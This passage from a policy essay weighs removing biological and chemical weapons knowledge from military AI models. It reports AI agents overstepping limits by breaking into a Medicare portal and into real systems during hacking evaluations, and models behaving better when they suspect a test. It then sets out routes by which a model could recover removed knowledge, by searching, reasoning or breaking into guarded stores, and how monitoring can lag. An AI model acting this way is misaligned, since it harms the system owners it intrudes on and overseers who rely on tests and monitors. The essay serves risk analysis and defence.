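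Military use makes both dangers harder to manage. An agent for cyber operations works best with direct internet access, so its commanders have a reason to end its isolation. Armed forces also need models that keep secrets and deceive an enemy, and CNAS worries that this behaviour could spread to situations where nobody has authorised it. Much of this has been argued but not measured, and CNAS acknowledges that models had behaved worse in experiments than in real use. However, the incidents of summer 2026, a few months after its paper appeared in March, support its argument.

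In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body. It then got into the Medicare portal without an account or password and retrieved both public and non-public data.

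OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

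Models have also broken into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records in response, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, moving it from "very low" to "low" and citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures.

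A model can do all this without any hostile aim, by pursuing its task too far. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence for a model that plots against its operators than for one that ignores limits. The second kind would still be a serious problem for a military, because an agent that strayed from an enemy network into a hospital's network in a neutral country could cause a diplomatic crisis whatever its aim.

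Tests may not show how often a model would ignore limits in real use, because it may behave better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Anthropic has published little about how this changes the model's behaviour. CNAS cites an experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its awareness of tests.

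### How a model could regain the knowledge

When the Medicare agent couldn't legitimately get information it was looking for, it broke in to get it. A military model without biological and chemical weapons knowledge could do the same to obtain that knowledge, either because a user asked it to find it or in pursuit of a goal of its own.

An AI agent might find the missing knowledge without breaking into any system. Filtered models can answer questions about a missing subject when they are given the right text, and an agent with internet access can look for that text itself. Even on an isolated network, it might find manuals on chemical defence or intelligence reports about foreign programmes. However, finding facts is easier than using them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who had only the internet did far worse than those with AI, although much of what they needed was presumably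 online. An AI agent reads faster than a novice, but without a background in the subject, it too could have trouble telling a sound paper from a poor one.

Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge. They distinguish a piece of knowledge, such as a fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces, often from different fields. Engineers can remove the facts they have thought of and still leave enough for the model to work out what is missing. The model might also arrive at an unfamiliar method that its monitors would be slower to recognise.

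The paper offers this mostly as an argument and doesn't measure how often it happens. It is probably more of a worry for chemistry than for biology, because much of chemistry follows from general rules that a military model would need for other work. Biology contains more facts that scientists could discover only by experiment, and a model can't deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about. Better reasoning would still help a model use scattered clues, so the protection is likely to weaken as models improve.

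The general model could also use its cyber capability to recover the removed knowledge. Under the proposal, that knowledge survives in a few well-guarded places, such as a specialist model, a stored module or a reference database, and the general model would be unusually good at breaking into them. A state that adopts the proposal should therefore keep them on machines not connected to any network the general model can reach. Any agent with internet access could still reach university servers and foreign laboratories.

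The best argument for removing the knowledge is that it adds steps, which helps even if none of them is impossible. A model that has the knowledge can answer a dangerous question in seconds, and the answer may look like any other line in the log. A model without it has to search, download documents and perhaps enter another system. Each step can fail and gives somebody a chance to notice, and the time the steps take may lead an impatient insider to give up.

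This works only if someone is monitoring the agent. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September at an address for public tip-offs, and nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. An agent looking for virology papers could have read many in that time.

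A ministry would need alarms that go off within minutes. CNAS recommends exercises in which testers assume the model is working against its operators and check whether the controls would catch it. The subject removed from the model, biological and chemical weapons, would make a good target for such an exercise. Testers could place harmless documents about it on a restricted server, instruct the agent to find them, and see how soon anyone noticed.

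### Dangerous requests that the model fails to recognise

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also fail to detect questions about it. Barez and colleagues call this a blind spot, and point out that a model's safeguards may depend on some of the knowledge that engineers want to remove.

Suppose an officer asks the general model to arrange the purchase and delivery of twenty items for a laboratory. Each is ordinary, but a chemist would see at once that together they make sense only for a weapon. A model with the chemist's knowledge might refuse or alert a supervisor, but the general model, which lacks it, would carry out the request. It can't explain how to make the weapon, but it can still do the buying, scheduling and bookkeeping, which may be all the help a user who already has the knowledge wants.

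This drawback mainly weakens the defence against expert insiders and governments, where removal already achieved the least. It also makes refusals less reliable when an armed force might rely on them to cover what the removal missed.

A separate classifier could fill the gap. Recognising a suspicious request takes much less knowledge than answering one, and the classifier can be a small model that produces only a warning. The ministry would have to accept a kind of safeguard that Claude Gov doesn't use, though it might object less if its own staff controlled the classifier and if the classifier alerted a supervisor instead of blocking the answer. The classifier wouldn't help after a theft, because the thief wouldn't run it.

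### An example with invented numbers

The biological risk that remains depends on how complete the removal is and how often knowledge is the obstacle:

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − c × k)

Here c is the share of the useful knowledge that stays out of the user's reach, after any searching, reasoning or retraining. The other quantity, k, is the share of attempts in which a lack of knowledge is what would stop the attacker. Suppose a small criminal group steals the model, the removal is 80% complete, and knowledge is the obstacle half the time. If the original risk is 100, the remaining risk is

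100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 60

The table applies the formula to all four dangers, using invented numbers. Each row starts from 100, so the rows show how far each danger shrinks, not how large it is.

| Danger | Completeness, c | Knowledge is the obstacle, k | Biological risk left | Cyber risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a small group | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | 100 |
| Rogue insider without a laboratory | 0.9 | 0.4 | 64 | 100 |
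| Government that breaks the treaty | 0.3 | 0.1 | 97 | 100 |
| Misaligned model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80 | 100 |

The government has a low c because it can retrain the model and a low k because it has scientists. The misaligned model has a low c because it may be able to find or steal the knowledge it lacks. If the criminals' copy could search equally well, their c would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the remaining risk from them would rise from 60 to 80.

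Better engineering can't reduce the risk below a certain point. Even a perfect removal, where c is 1, leaves the criminals' risk at 50, because something other than knowledge decides the outcome in half of all attempts. A good open-weight model would also lower k, since the group could get the knowledge from it.

For cyber risk, c is zero because the developer removes nothing:

100 × (1 − 0 × k) = 100

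The result does not depend on k. If the biological and cyber risks from theft were equal at the start, their total would fall from 200 to 160, or by a fifth. If the cyber risk were three times as large as the biological one, the total would fall from 400 to 360, or by a tenth.
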